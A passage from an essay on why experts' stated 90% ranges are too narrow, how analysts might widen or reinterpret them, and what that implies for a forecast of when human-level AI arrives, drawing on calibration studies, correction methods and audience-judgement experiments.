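The 14,800 forecasts provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would, because everyone surveyed in a quarter was predicting the same number. None of the 280 ranges from the first quarter of 2008 contained the actual result, a fall of 47.2%. The surveys cover only about sixteen years of market history, so a few unusual years have a large effect on the coverage figure.

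Lin and Bier (2008), in *A study of expert overconfidence*, used roughly 5,000 intervals, each stated at 90% confidence, from experts in many fields who were answering seed questions. Cooke and colleagues had collected the intervals at the Technical University of Delft and elsewhere. Lin and Bier found significant differences in overconfidence among studies, among experts on the same panel and among questions in the same study.

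Expertise seems to help people state intervals that contain the truth. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 93 experts gave 75% intervals for four outcomes. Their intervals contained an average of 1.82 of the four true values, compared with the three expected from calibrated experts. The intervals of the 1,459 non-experts contained an average of 0.49. Widening the experts' intervals by as much as the non-experts' needed would have made them far too wide.

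### Why the bounds end up too close together

Soll and Klayman pointed out that random error in placing the bounds lowers coverage even if the average width is exactly right. Low coverage therefore doesn't prove that people aim for ranges that are too narrow. Suppose an expert's 90% intervals should be 10 units wide, but half of them are 5 units wide and the other half are 15. If the truth follows a bell curve, the narrow intervals contain it 59% of the time and the wide ones 99%, for an average of 79%. Narrowing an interval lowers coverage more than widening it by the same amount raises it, because values near the middle of a bell curve are more likely than values further out.

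To separate this effect from a real tendency to give narrow ranges, Soll and Klayman compared the average width of people's intervals with the average size of their errors. For 90% intervals and bell-curve errors, the comparison is

$$M = \frac{\text{average width}}{4.12 \times \text{average distance from midpoint to truth}}$$

The 4.12 is there because a calibrated expert's 90% interval is about four times as wide as the expert's average error. When $M$ is 1, the widths are right on average, however much they vary. In the example above, $M$ is 1 even though coverage is low. Soll and Klayman found intervals that were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been. Random error therefore explains part of the low coverage, but people also give ranges that are too narrow on average.

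The same is true of working experts. Lin and Wang (2009), in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, applied the measure to 4,562 intervals in the Delft data, from 203 experts on 27 panels. The average value of $M$ was 0.54, so the intervals were a little over half as wide as they should have been. The panels ranged from 0.15 to 1.04. Those on office rents, option prices and temperatures in buildings gave ranges close to the right width, while the panel on movable flood barriers was among the worst. (Because $M$ compares averages, questions with very large numbers can dominate it, as Lin and Wang note.)

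In *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007), Juslin, Winman and Hansson suggest that people state narrow ranges because they rely on a few examples they can remember. A person asked for the population of an unfamiliar country recalls some similar countries and uses their populations to set the range. According to this theory, people describe their few examples accurately but wrongly assume that those examples are representative of all the cases.

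Suppose someone recalls five similar cases and gives the lowest and highest values as the range, feeling almost certain that the answer lies between them. If the new case comes from the same population, it is equally likely to hold any rank among the six. It will be the lowest one time in six and the highest one time in six, so the range will contain it only two-thirds of the time. With three remembered cases, the range will contain it only half the time.

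The theory also predicts that people should be overconfident when they produce ranges but not when they judge ranges supplied by someone else. To judge a supplied range, a person can count how many remembered cases fall inside it, and that share is correct on average even in a small sample. In the experiments described earlier, overconfidence did almost disappear when people judged ranges that others had supplied. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a newer theory of judgement, gives the same explanation for the difference between the two tasks. *The samplr package*, a software tool for simulating such judgements, also assumes that people stop after a fixed number of samples.

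But the difference between the tasks does not always appear. Budescu and Du (2007), in *Coherence and Consistency of Investors' Probability Judgments*, had the same people judge probabilities and give intervals for the same stocks, using identical information. They found no difference in miscalibration when they measured it the same way in both tasks. Their participants were only slightly miscalibrated, so changing the task could not have reduced overconfidence by much.

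Experts can also leave things out without noticing. Brown gives the example of a cost estimate that assumes the design will not change, although the expert who made it might, if asked, call a change very likely. Some researchers think people narrow their ranges for a social reason, to be informative, which would make the stated 90% a poor guide to what they believe.

The right correction depends on why the intervals are too narrow. If people consistently give intervals half as wide as they should be, doubling every interval fixes them. If the cause is random error, no single factor will correct them all. In the example with alternating narrow and wide intervals, multiplying every width by 1.55 brings average coverage to 90%, but the narrow intervals still contain the truth only 80% of the time, while the wide ones almost always do. If experts base their intervals on a small sample of remembered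 cases, one who can recall three cases needs a larger correction than one who can recall twenty.

### How far to widen

The simplest correction multiplies the width of every range by the same factor. If intervals are 40% as wide as they should be, the factor is 1/0.4, or 2.5. An analyst who knows only the coverage can estimate the factor by assuming that errors follow a bell curve. Intervals with 50% coverage must then be about 2.4 times as wide to reach 90%, and those with the 45% coverage in Brown's table must be about 2.75 times as wide.

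The handbook that US military agencies use for cost and schedule risk makes a milder correction, telling analysts to treat an expert's range as covering only 70% of the uncertainty. Brown traces the rule to a 1970s survey by Capen, in which 1,000 petroleum engineers gave ranges for ten general knowledge questions, such as the area of Canada. Capen concluded that experts rarely account for more than 60% of the possible outcomes and never for more than 70%.

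The rule uses the top of Capen's scale, which favors the experts. On a bell curve, a 90% range is 1.59 times as wide as a 70% range. Widening a range by that factor raises its coverage to only about 66% if it started at 45%. Brown also concluded that the 70% figure is probably optimistic, but expected decision-makers to resist a larger adjustment and thought it might offend the experts.

Organisers of sports tournaments arrived at a similar correction by trial and error, according to a comment by one of them on *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), the blog post that proposed stretching naive ranges by a factor of 1.5. To set the initial standard deviation for new players' strength in a ratings system, tournament directors were asked to imagine the best and worst newcomers they expected and divide the difference by six. Dividing by six didn't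 work, but dividing by four, which makes the standard deviation 1.5 times as large, has worked well.

The choice of factor makes a large difference to a range like Bengio's, which ran from 5 to 20 years after 2023. Stretching it by 2.5 around its midpoint would put the lower bound in about 2017, six years before he made the forecast. Since waiting times can't be negative, it makes more sense to stretch by ratios. His range runs from half of 10 years to twice 10 years. A stretch factor of 2.5 turns that "twice" into 2 to the power 2.5, or about 5.7 times, so the new range runs from 1.8 to 57 years. The corrections above then give these dates:

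| Correction | Stretch factor | Bengio's 90% range becomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2028–2043 |
| Defence handbook's 70% rule | 1.59 | 2026–2053 |
| Average of the Delft panels | 1.85 | 2026–2059 |
| Intervals 40% as wide as needed | 2.5 | 2025–2080 |

The upper bound moves by 10 years under the mildest correction and 37 under the strongest. None of these factors comes from forecasts about AI, and nothing in Bengio's statement shows which one to use.

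All of them also assume that errors follow the bell curve, which makes very large errors rare. Another comment on *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* cites research on physical measurements in which large errors were much more common and the distribution of errors was sometimes close to a Cauchy distribution, a curve with far more extreme values. If errors follow a Cauchy distribution, a 50% range must be widened by a factor of 6.3, instead of 2.4, to reach 90% coverage. Analysts can estimate the spread of typical errors from a modest number of past answers, but a 90% range depends on the rare large errors, and they will have seen few of those.

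### Estimating the correction from an expert's own record

Clemen and Lichtendahl developed a method that estimates a separate correction for each expert. Like Cooke's classical model, it uses seed questions, but it adjusts a badly calibrated expert's answers instead of giving that expert little or no weight, as Cooke's model would. They argue that some correction after experts have answered is necessary because better questioning and training reduce overconfidence but don't eliminate it.

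The expert gives a 5% quantile $L$, a median $R$ and a 95% quantile $U$ for each question. The analyst corrects them with three multipliers:

$$R^* = \beta R, \qquad L^* = R^* - \alpha_L (R - L), \qquad U^* = R^* + \alpha_U (U - R)$$

The first multiplier, $\beta$, moves the whole range up or down. The other two stretch its lower and upper parts separately, so an expert who mainly underestimates the chance of high values gets a larger correction to the upper part. The analyst starts with very vague assumptions about the multipliers and updates them based on how well each combination would have predicted the known answers. This Bayesian method produces a range of plausible multipliers instead of a single set.

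They tried it on one expert from a study of the danger of space debris to crewed spacecraft. The expert had estimated how many radar-trackable objects entered orbit in each of 26 years, starting in the early 1960s. The expert's 90% intervals missed the true number 18 times, when two or three misses would be expected. The medians rose steadily from 242 to 680, while the true numbers fluctuated between 12 and 823.

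The typical estimates of the multipliers were 0.41 for $\beta$, 2.07 for the lower part of the range and 7.73 for the upper part. For the following year, the expert gave a median of 712 and a range of 572 to 865. Applying the multipliers lowers the median to 292 and the lower bound to 2, and raises the upper bound to about 1,475. The full calculation, which also allows for uncertainty about the multipliers, gives a median of 335 and a range of 2 to 1,490.

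The corrected range is five times as wide as the original and rules out very little. It may fairly summarize what this expert knew, but someone who consulted the expert to narrow down the possibilities has gained almost nothing and might do better to use the past yearly figures directly.

A second version of the method treats the experts on a panel as members of one population and uses each expert's record to help correct the others as well. It can therefore correct an expert who has answered no seed questions. If a new space-debris expert gave a range of 400 to 500, the method would change it to 38 to 1,202, nearly twelve times as wide. The correction is this large because the seven experts on the panel did badly, and the analyst has no reason to expect the next one to do better.

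Pooling of this kind could help when every expert on a panel does badly. Lin and Wang point out that a weighted average then has no good expert to favour, and they suggest widening the ranges with a Bayesian model as a possible alternative.

The statistician Leonard Savage objected in 1971 to any correction that experts might come to know about. If an expert suspects that the analyst will adjust the answers, Savage warned, "you and he may well be on the escalator to perdition." An expert who expects the range to be doubled may halve it in advance, and the analyst may then double it again. Clemen and Lichtendahl admit they have no strong counterargument, but they believe most experts would like to be calibrated.

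An honest expert who learns to give wider ranges can also make an old correction too large. In a study by Goldenson and Stoddard that Brown reviews, graduate students with industry experience gave ranges for software projects. The ranges were supposed to contain the truth every time, but only 10% did in the first round. After the researchers told the students that they were overconfident, the figure rose to 50% in the second round and 70% in the third. A correction based on the first round would have been much too large by the third. The finance chiefs, by contrast, barely changed after their misses, so an old correction might still suit them. A reader who doesn't know whether an expert has already widened a range can't tell whether an old correction still fits.

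### Whether one correction fits everybody

Alpert and Raiffa, whose early experiments did much to establish that stated ranges are too narrow, warned against simply telling people to widen them, writing that there was too much variation between questions and between people. The psychologist Jon Baron similarly argued, in reply to *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges*, that no mathematical fix would work consistently for a psychological problem.

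The Delft data show how inaccurate a single widening factor would be. The average interval was 54% as wide as it should have been, so the natural factor is 1.85. The table below applies this factor to the panels with the lowest and highest values of $M$ and to an average panel, assuming that errors follow a bell curve around the right centre. The interval score described earlier, which adds an interval's width to a penalty for misses, shows whether widening helps. Lower scores are better, and scores are measured in standard deviations of the errors.

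| Width as a share of what is needed | Coverage before | Coverage after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (lowest panel) | 19% | 35% | 12.0 | 9.4 |
| 54% (average) | 63% | 90% | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| 104% (highest panel) | 91% | 99.8% | 4.1 | 6.3 |

The factor improves the average panel's score by about as much as it worsens the score of the panel that was already calibrated. The most overconfident panel's score also improves, although its widened 90% ranges still miss the truth about two times in three. Since most of the panels were overconfident, someone who knew nothing else about a panel would do better on average to widen its ranges. The widened ranges would contain the truth 90% of the time across the whole collection, but for a particular panel the rate could be anywhere from 35% to almost 100%.

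Members of the same panel also differ. Lin and Wang took the ratio of each actual error to the error implied by the interval's width, and split the within-panel variance of the ratio's logarithm into three parts. Differences between experts accounted for 0.236, differences between questions for 0.340, and the remainder was 1.272. If errors are normally distributed, chance variation in single outcomes would alone produce a variance of about 1.23, which leaves little of the remainder to explain.

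The variance between experts is small compared with the variance due to luck, but it matters a great deal for a correction. An expert who is one standard deviation more overconfident than the panel average needs a stretch factor 1.6 times as large as the average expert's. If the panel needs a factor of 1.85, this expert needs about 3, and an expert who is one standard deviation less overconfident than average needs only 1.14. Stretching both experts' intervals by 1.85 would give the first 69% coverage and the second 99%.

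It is less clear whether an analyst can tell which expert is which. Lin and Bier counted only hits and misses and concluded that experts differ enough to justify weighting them differently. They thought that much of the apparent difference between questions was luck. Using the finer measure, Lin and Wang found more variation between questions than between experts, and they doubt that choosing experts by seed questions helps much. A hit-or-miss count discards information, since one of two nearly identical intervals can count as a hit and the other as a miss. But the attempt to separate hard questions from bad luck relies on the minority of questions with several known outcomes, and Lin and Wang call for more data on this point.

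A widening factor may also go out of date. Boutros and colleagues calculated that the finance chiefs' ranges had 36.8% coverage up to 2011 and 24.0% afterwards. An analyst in 2011 who used the bell curve to bring the earlier figure up to 80% would have chosen a factor of about 2.7. Applied to the later forecasts, that factor would have raised coverage from 24% to roughly 59%, but the corrected ranges would still have missed about twice as often as 80% intervals should. Some of the change may be luck, because the later period covers only about six years of returns, but either way an old correction may not suit new forecasts.

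The right factor also depends on the stated level. The people studied by Budescu and Du made their 90% intervals too narrow but their 50% intervals too wide, so widening both by the same factor would have improved the first and made the second worse. One reason may be that people hardly change the width when the level changes. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes a study in which software developers gave equally wide ranges whether they were asked for 90%, 75% or 50%. But the 50% ranges in Brown's table contained the truth only 21% of the time, and those of Alpert and Raiffa's subjects 33%, so 50% ranges needed widening in some studies and narrowing in others.

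### Ranges in the wrong place

Widening works best when experts' best guesses are about right on average, as they were for the finance chiefs. If the whole range is too high or too low, an analyst who only widens it must extend both ends a long way to reach a true value that lies beyond only one of them.

Of the space-debris expert's 18 misses, for example, 12 were below the range and only six above it. Stretching all 26 ranges by a factor of 2.5 around their medians would raise the number of hits from 8 to 15, or 58%, counting one answer that falls exactly on the new bound. Nine of the 11 remaining misses would be on the low side. Getting 23 hits would take a factor of about 5, which would put several of the lower bounds below zero, and a count of objects can't be negative. This is why Clemen and Lichtendahl's method has a multiplier that moves the median as well as two that stretch the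 range.

In the experiments of *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, people's 90% intervals contained the truth only 30% to 35% of the time, and most of the misses were ranges that were too high. The scale had a lower limit but no upper limit, so there was more room to guess too high than too low. Lopsided errors are common for quantities with this kind of scale.

When experts have erred in the same direction before, an analyst can shift their ranges instead of widening them. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who survey experts about American democracy, does this with probabilities. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists the experts' median forecasts for six events alongside a second set corrected for the experts' pessimism. Such a correction depends on a record of similar forecasts that shows which way the experts lean. A first-time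 event, such as the arrival of human-level AI, has no earlier arrivals to show whether experts tend to expect it too soon or too late.

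## The view that an interval is a guess balancing accuracy against usefulness

The psychologist Ilan Yaniv and the statistician Dean Foster proposed in the 1990s that people usually choose a range the way they choose how precisely to speak. On this view, the width shows how precisely they think they know the quantity, and the 90% attached to the range has little effect on the width. Widening an expert's range corrects a mistake only if the expert was trying to give a 90% range and made it too narrow.

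If you ask a friend when they will arrive for dinner, they might say "5:30ish". "Between 5 and 8" is far more likely to be right but little help to the cook. A forecaster of next year's inflation has a similar choice between 5%, 4–6% and 2–20%. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, argue that the norms of conversation discourage answers as wide as 2–20%. Listeners can tell at once whether a forecast is informative, but they find out only later whether it was right, so they reward precision first.

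### The trade-off between error and width

Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, tested which estimates listeners prefer by asking people to rank them. One question was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. The researchers told participants the answer, 159, and asked whether 140–150 or 50–300 was the better estimate. Most participants (90%) preferred the first range, although only the second contains the answer.

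To explain such choices, Yaniv and Foster measure an error against the precision the speaker claimed. Their normalized error is the distance from the middle of the range to the truth, divided by the width:

$$\text{normalized error} = \frac{|t - m|}{g}$$

where $t$ is the truth, $m$ the midpoint and $g$ the width. A range contains the truth when its normalized error is 0.5 or less. Take two other estimates of UN membership, 120–140 and 130–132. Both are too low by about the same amount, but the first has a normalized error of 29/20, or about 1.5, and the second has one of 28/2, or 14. A hit rate counts both as misses and ignores the difference.

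In their model, listeners dislike both normalized error and width, and the two dislikes add up. A simple version uses the logarithm of the width:

$$\text{dislike} = \frac{|t - m|}{g} + k \ln g$$

where $k$ is the weight a listener gives to informativeness. With this formula, anyone who prefers 140–150 to 50–300 must have a $k$ of at least 0.42.

A speaker who wants to please such listeners doesn't know the truth, but may have a sense of how far off the guess is likely to be. If the speaker expects an average error of $E$, the expected dislike is lowest when the width is $E/k$. This calculation doesn't use the stated confidence level, whereas in the interval score that level determines the penalty for a miss. If errors follow a bell curve, a $k$ of 0.42 leads to ranges that contain the truth 66% of the time, and a $k$ of 0.6 to ranges that contain it about half the time. The theory therefore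 predicts low coverage even for speakers who know exactly how uncertain they are.

The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern, in *Good Guesses* (2021), arrived at a similar idea from a general theory of guessing. They hold that people choose the guess that best balances accuracy and informativeness, where a guess is more informative the more possible answers it rules out. They value a guess at $p \times J^{r}$, where $p$ is the probability that it is true, $r$ is the share of possible answers it rules out, and $J$ is larger for people who care more about being informative.

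Suppose Joe has a 45% chance of winning an election, Don 35% and Ron 20%. "Joe" rules out two of the three answers, while "Joe or Don" rules out only one but is more likely to be true. "Joe" is the better guess of the two if $J$ is above about 5.6. "Don" is never the best guess, because it rules out as many answers as "Joe" but is less likely to be true.

The theory also explains why the form of the question matters. When people are asked for a range for the population of the United Kingdom, they have a reason to answer "60 to 80 million" rather than "50 to 100 million", because the narrower range rules out more. When they are asked instead for a number they are 95% sure is below the true population, "60 million" is no more informative than "50 million", since each is a single number, so the pressure to be narrow should disappear. In Soll and Klayman's comparison, ranges meant to contain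 the truth 80% of the time did so 39% of the time when people gave a single range and 57% when they gave the two bounds separately.

But coverage of 57% is still well below 80%, and the theory can produce figures that low only if experts value informativeness highly. Suppose the possible values span 100 units and an expert's uncertainty is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The expert's best guess then has 90% coverage if $J$ is about 3 and 84% if it is 6. Coverage falls to 50% only when $J$ reaches about 580. Some natural guesses need values that high. In a field of 42 candidates, where the favourite has a 50% chance, one rival has 10% and the others have 1% each, naming only the favourite requires a $J$ of more than 2,000. But a theory that allows $J$ to be anywhere from 3 to 2,000 can fit almost any coverage, so low coverage alone is weak evidence for it.

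Quillien et al. (2025) offer a reason for guessing this way. They treat a guess as a compressed report of everything the speaker believes, so "Germany will win" also gives the listener some idea of the other teams' chances.

### Ranges that ignore the stated level

Better evidence comes from changing the stated confidence level and seeing whether people change their ranges. In *Better Sure than Safe?*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken divided 105 computer science students into four groups and gave them the same short description of a programming task. Each student estimated how many hours they would need, then gave a minimum and a maximum. The groups differed only in how confident the students had to be that the true figure would fall in that range. The researchers divided each range's width by the student's best guess so that they could compare fast and slow programmers. The last column below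 gives the widths the researchers would have expected if the 50% group had got its ranges right and errors followed a bell curve.

| Level requested | Students | Median relative width | Expected relative width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 26 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 24 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 27 | 0.7 | 3.1 |

The students who had to be almost certain gave slightly narrower ranges than those who needed only an even chance. Jørgensen and colleagues warn against concluding that people can't tell 50% from 99%, because each student saw only one confidence level. Someone who had to give both ranges for the same task would probably make the 99% range wider.

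Working professionals did much the same. In *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals*, Jørgensen paid 62 developers their normal fees to estimate the work needed to build a program that recommends running shoes. Half of them, chosen at random, gave 80% ranges and the other half gave 98% ranges. The instructions explained that 98% meant 98 times out of 100 in similar situations. Based on the errors in past projects, a 98% range should have been about 2.5 times as wide as an 80% one. The median relative widths were 0.44 and 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jørgensen concludes that developers ignore the confidence level, which would make "overconfidence" the wrong name for their narrow ranges.

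The developers may not have known how to tell 80% from 98%. But people seem to know that their ranges fall short of the requested confidence level. Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, ran five experiments with general knowledge questions and found that people could be 50% sure or less of ranges they had given as 90% ranges. Langnickel and Zeisberger (2016), in *Do we measure overconfidence?*, found that people's confidence in their own ranges stayed the same when the experimenters asked for a different confidence level.

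These results are hard to explain if people base their ranges on a few remembered cases. Someone who remembers five cases could use the highest and lowest for a 90% range and drop them for a 50% range, so we would have no reason to expect the two ranges to be equally wide. We would expect equal widths if people are giving the range they would give in conversation.

### Errors measured in widths

Yaniv and Foster next examined the ranges people produce. They put 42 general knowledge questions, such as the height of Mount Everest and the date of the first transatlantic flight, to three groups of 43 or 44 people. The first group answered as if a friend had asked in casual conversation. Each question came with several scales, from one that covered every possible answer to one marked in single years or similarly small units, and they marked one interval on whichever scale they felt comfortable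 with. The second group gave 95% intervals. The third gave a best guess, plus or minus the error they expected.

| Format | Coverage | Typical width | Typical normalized error | Errors of more than 10 widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of scale | 55% | 11.4 | 0.70 | 1.8% |
| 95% interval | 43% | 13.2 | 1.08 | 5.5% |
| Best guess, plus or minus | 45% | 12.9 | 0.71 | 2% |

People did not give significantly wider ranges when told to be 95% sure than when told to talk as if to a friend. In the casual format, 80% of the true answers lay within 1.5 range widths of the midpoint, and 88% within 2.5. A person who names a particular decade for a historical event is therefore likely to be wrong by at most two decades, and very unlikely to be wrong by a century.

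But the truth falls far outside these ranges more often than it would under a bell curve, which makes it very hard to turn them into real 95% intervals. Under a bell curve, going from 43% to 95% coverage takes a stretch factor of about 3.5. Yaniv and Foster calculated the factor each person in the second group needed, and the lowest was 5 and the median was 17. (The Cauchy distribution would give about 16.) With 42 questions, each person's factor depends on their two or three worst answers, so it is only rough. Still, someone who puts the population of the United States at 200 to 260 million would have to say 80 to 380 million at a factor of 5, and at a factor of 17 the lower bound would be negative. Students who saw these corrected ranges in class often called them worthless.

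Yaniv and Foster suggest reading a range as a prediction of the size of the error instead. Since the typical error for 95% ranges was about as large as the range's width, a reader would take Bengio's range as a guess of roughly 2035 that could easily be wrong by 15 years. This is only a rough guide, because the error figure comes from students answering trivia questions. On this view, comparing ranges matters more. If Bengio had given a 3-year range for some other milestone, the reader should infer that he thinks he knows that date about five times as precisely, however often his ranges contain the truth.

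A low hit rate can also hide expertise. If an expert's errors are half as large as a layperson's and the expert's ranges are half as wide, both will have the same hit rate, but the expert's answers are twice as precise. Yaniv and Foster suggest this may be why business managers answering questions about their own industries have had hit rates no better than laypeople's.

Two findings limit what a reader can infer from the width of a range. Langnickel and Zeisberger found large differences in how confident people were in their own ranges, so a narrow range may come from someone who knows more or from someone who is less bothered by being wrong. Comparing two ranges from the same expert avoids this problem, but the second finding still applies. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people answer as coarsely as they liked and found that they often gave answers they had too little confidence in,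 because a safer answer would have been too vague. They did this most when they knew least. An expert who knows almost nothing about a question may therefore give a range that is much too narrow, even compared with that expert's other ranges. Letting people answer "don't know" allowed them to avoid giving such answers, but analysts seldom offer that option when they need a number from every panel member.

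### Whether a request for 90% should change the answer

Critics of this view accept that "5:30ish" is a good answer in everyday conversation. But they argue that a researcher who asks for a 90% range is asking for something specific, which the expert can provide simply by widening the usual guess. They consider it a mistake to give a conversational range instead, and think an expert who understands percentages has little excuse for doing so.

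Defenders reply that people misunderstand the request because it is so unusual. Almost every question people answer under uncertainty calls for a guess, however it is worded ("What do you think will happen?", "Who is likely to win?", "Where is your money?"), so it is not surprising if they hear "give me a 90% interval" as another request for one. Defenders compare this mistake to one people often make in the Stroop task, where they must name the colour of the ink a word is printed in but blurt out the word itself. That mistake comes from a reading habit that serves them well everywhere else.

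They also point out that most experiments gave participants no reason to do better, and that coverage is too easy to fake to be worth rewarding. Experimenters could instead reward a good interval score. If people narrow their ranges to be informative, such rewards should lead them to give wider ones. Some evidence supports this. In one set of experiments, paying participants and asking them about frequencies reduced measured overconfidence by about 65%.

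This reply may clear experts of irrationality, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose the height of a dyke. If the defenders are right, a conversational range never had a probability attached to it. It is then better to ask experts a different question, and Teigen and Jørgensen suggest asking which high and low values are improbable, or asking for the two bounds separately.

### How audiences judge a range

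If experts give narrow ranges to satisfy an audience, the audience should prefer narrow ranges. Jørgensen and colleagues showed 37 software professionals two imaginary developers' estimates for five tasks, and the hours each task actually took. Both developers claimed 90% confidence in their ranges. The first developer's ranges contained three of the five true values. The second's were mostly two to four times as wide and contained four. As managers, 35 of the 37 would have preferred the first developer's estimates. Most also thought the first developer knew more about the tasks, though more of them thought the second knew how uncertain the work was than thought the first did. In an interview, a software developer had told the researchers that a very wide range would look like a total lack of competence.

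A larger survey gave a similar result. In *The Use of Precision of Software Development Effort Estimates to Communicate Uncertainty*, Jørgensen asked 236 software professionals in Poland, Romania and Ukraine to compare four estimates of the same project: 1,020 hours, 1,000 hours, 900–1,100 hours and 500–1,500 hours. Of these respondents, 74% thought the developer who said 900–1,100 seemed the most competent, and 9% chose the one who said 500–1,500. Half of them then learned that the project had taken 800 hours, and the other half that it had taken 1,200. Only the wider range contains either figure, but 69% of the first group and 55% of the second called 900–1,100 the most accurate estimate, and about half of each group called 500–1,500 the least accurate.

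Other audiences have judged forecasts strictly by whether the outcome fell within the stated range. In an experiment reported in *The boundary effect* (Teigen, Løhre and Hohle, 2018), 248 Americans read two geologists' forecasts of how far a flood would spread. One gave a 50% chance of 4–7 km and the other a 90% chance of 2–9 km. Assuming a bell curve, these are almost exactly the same forecast stated at two confidence levels. The flood then reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, always outside the first range but not the second. On a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct), participants gave the first geologist 3.2 on average and the second 6.1. They understood the percentages well enough to say that the second geologist was more certain, but they still marked the first one down for a miss, even though a 50% range should miss half the time.

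In another of their five experiments, a hydrologist predicted that a lake would rise by 20–60 cm. Students rated that forecast as about equally accurate whether the lake rose by 40, 50 or 60 cm, but much less accurate when it rose by 70 cm. When a colleague predicted a single value, 40 cm, the ratings fell steadily as the actual rise increased. In a third experiment, some students read a narrow forecast and others a wide one. The narrow forecast's most likely value was closer to the outcome, but the wide forecast got better ratings because it contained the outcome. Stating the confidence levels made no difference.

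Teigen and colleagues think their results are compatible with Yaniv and Foster's, whose participants said which estimate they preferred, not which was more accurate. They add that the wide ranges in the earlier work were misleading, as when people chose between 730–780 and 700–1,500 miles for a distance of 713. But people also rejected the range 50–300 when the true value was 159, which is close to the middle. Jørgensen's software professionals, too, were judging accuracy, not preference. They may have differed because they make plans from such estimates, or because they had to pick one of four estimates instead of rating each.

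In the first of the five experiments, before anyone knew the outcome, 88% of participants thought that a geologist with a narrow range was more certain than one with a wide range, and 87% thought that the geologist with the narrow range used more advanced models. Once the outcome fell outside the narrow range, they rated that geologist's forecast as less correct. An expert who forecasts an event decades away therefore has a reason to keep the range narrow, because it makes a better impression now and the expert may never be judged on the outcome.

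## Whether width ranks estimates by reliability when coverage is poor

Even if ranges stated at 90% confidence miss the truth half the time, their widths may still help a reader judge which estimates are more reliable. If one range is three times as wide as another, its estimate may also have the larger error. Readers may use widths this way to rank one expert's answers to several questions, or to decide which of several experts to believe on the same question.

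### What each ranking requires

Ranking questions by the width of an expert's ranges works if the expert gives wider ranges for harder questions. The ranking can still work when all the ranges are much too narrow, as long as they are too narrow by roughly the same factor.

An expert can state a narrow range out of boldness as well as knowledge, so the narrowest range identifies the best-informed expert only if knowledge affects the widths more than boldness does.

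Expressed confidence can help rank one person's forecasts by accuracy even when it fails to rank people by skill. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) compares the wording of forecasts on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website, with their accuracy. More skilled forecasters used more uncertain language overall, but individual forecasts tended to be more accurate when the language was less uncertain. The researchers suggest that people are right more often when they feel surer, while good forecasters feel less sure in general. If so, a person's confident forecasts deserve more trust than their hesitant ones, but confidence is a poor reason to choose one person over another. The study measured wording rather than intervals, so it doesn't show whether the same pattern holds for widths.

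To test whether widths rank questions, an analyst lists them by width and by absolute error, meaning the distance from the middle of the range to the truth, and compares the two orders. Suppose an expert gives 90% ranges for five dates, and the outcomes are these:

| Width of range (years) | Error (years) | Rank by width | Rank by error | Truth inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | no |
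| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 | no |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 3 | yes |
| 20 | 15 | 5 | 5 | no |

The rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a question's two ranks and $n$ is the number of questions. It is 1 when the orders match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Here it is 0.8, although only two of the five ranges contain the truth. (With just five questions, unrelated widths and errors would still produce a correlation that high about 7% of the time.)

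Comparing the widths of ranges with the errors only makes sense on a common scale. Suppose somebody gives a range of plus or minus 10% around every guess. On a quiz that mixes the heights of buildings with the populations of countries, both the widths and the errors will be far larger for the populations. The rank correlation between them will be high, although the person has no idea which guesses are more reliable. Dividing widths and errors by the size of the quantity removes this effect, as does asking only for percentages of a similar size.

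### How much of the order survives

Suppose an expert's errors follow bell curves, and the proper 90% intervals for three dates would be 10, 20 and 40 years wide. The expert states intervals of 4, 8 and 16 years, each 40% of its proper width. Each interval has only a 49% chance of containing the truth, but their widths have the correct order and ratios. A reader who doubts the stated 90% can still correctly infer that the expert knows the first date about four times as precisely as the third.

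Even a perfect order predicts individual errors poorly, because a shaky estimate is sometimes right by luck. Take two estimates with independent, bell-shaped errors centred on zero, and let the spread (standard deviation) of one be $k$ times that of the other. The chance that the estimate with the larger spread also has the larger error is

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan k$$

We can see why by dividing each error by its own spread, ignoring the signs, and plotting the two results as a point on a graph. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin within the 90 degrees between the axes. The estimate with the larger spread has the larger error whenever the point lies within $\arctan k$ of that estimate's axis. When $k$ is 2, that angle is 63.4 degrees, so this happens 70% of the time.

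| Ratio of the two spreads | Chance that the larger spread has the larger error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 63% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 4 | 84% |
| 10 | 94% |

If one range is twice as wide as another, a reader who assumes the wider one has the larger error will be wrong three times in ten, even if the expert has judged the uncertainty perfectly. Small differences in width are almost no help in predicting which error is larger.

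The same luck limits how strongly widths can correlate with errors. Suppose one standard deviation in the spreads across questions corresponds to a factor of two. On a logarithmic scale, perfectly judged widths would then correlate with the errors at only about 0.53. If the expert's widths also contain random error of the same size, the correlation falls to 0.37. A study would need about 55 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that weak, so a small study that finds no correlation is poor evidence that widths are uninformative.

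A bias shared by all the estimates does more damage. Suppose two estimates have spreads of 1 and 4, and the expert states 90% intervals that would be right if the errors were centred on zero. But both estimates are too low by 2 on average:

| | Spread of 1 | Spread of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the 90% interval | 3.3 | 13.2 |
| Coverage without the bias | 90% | 90% |
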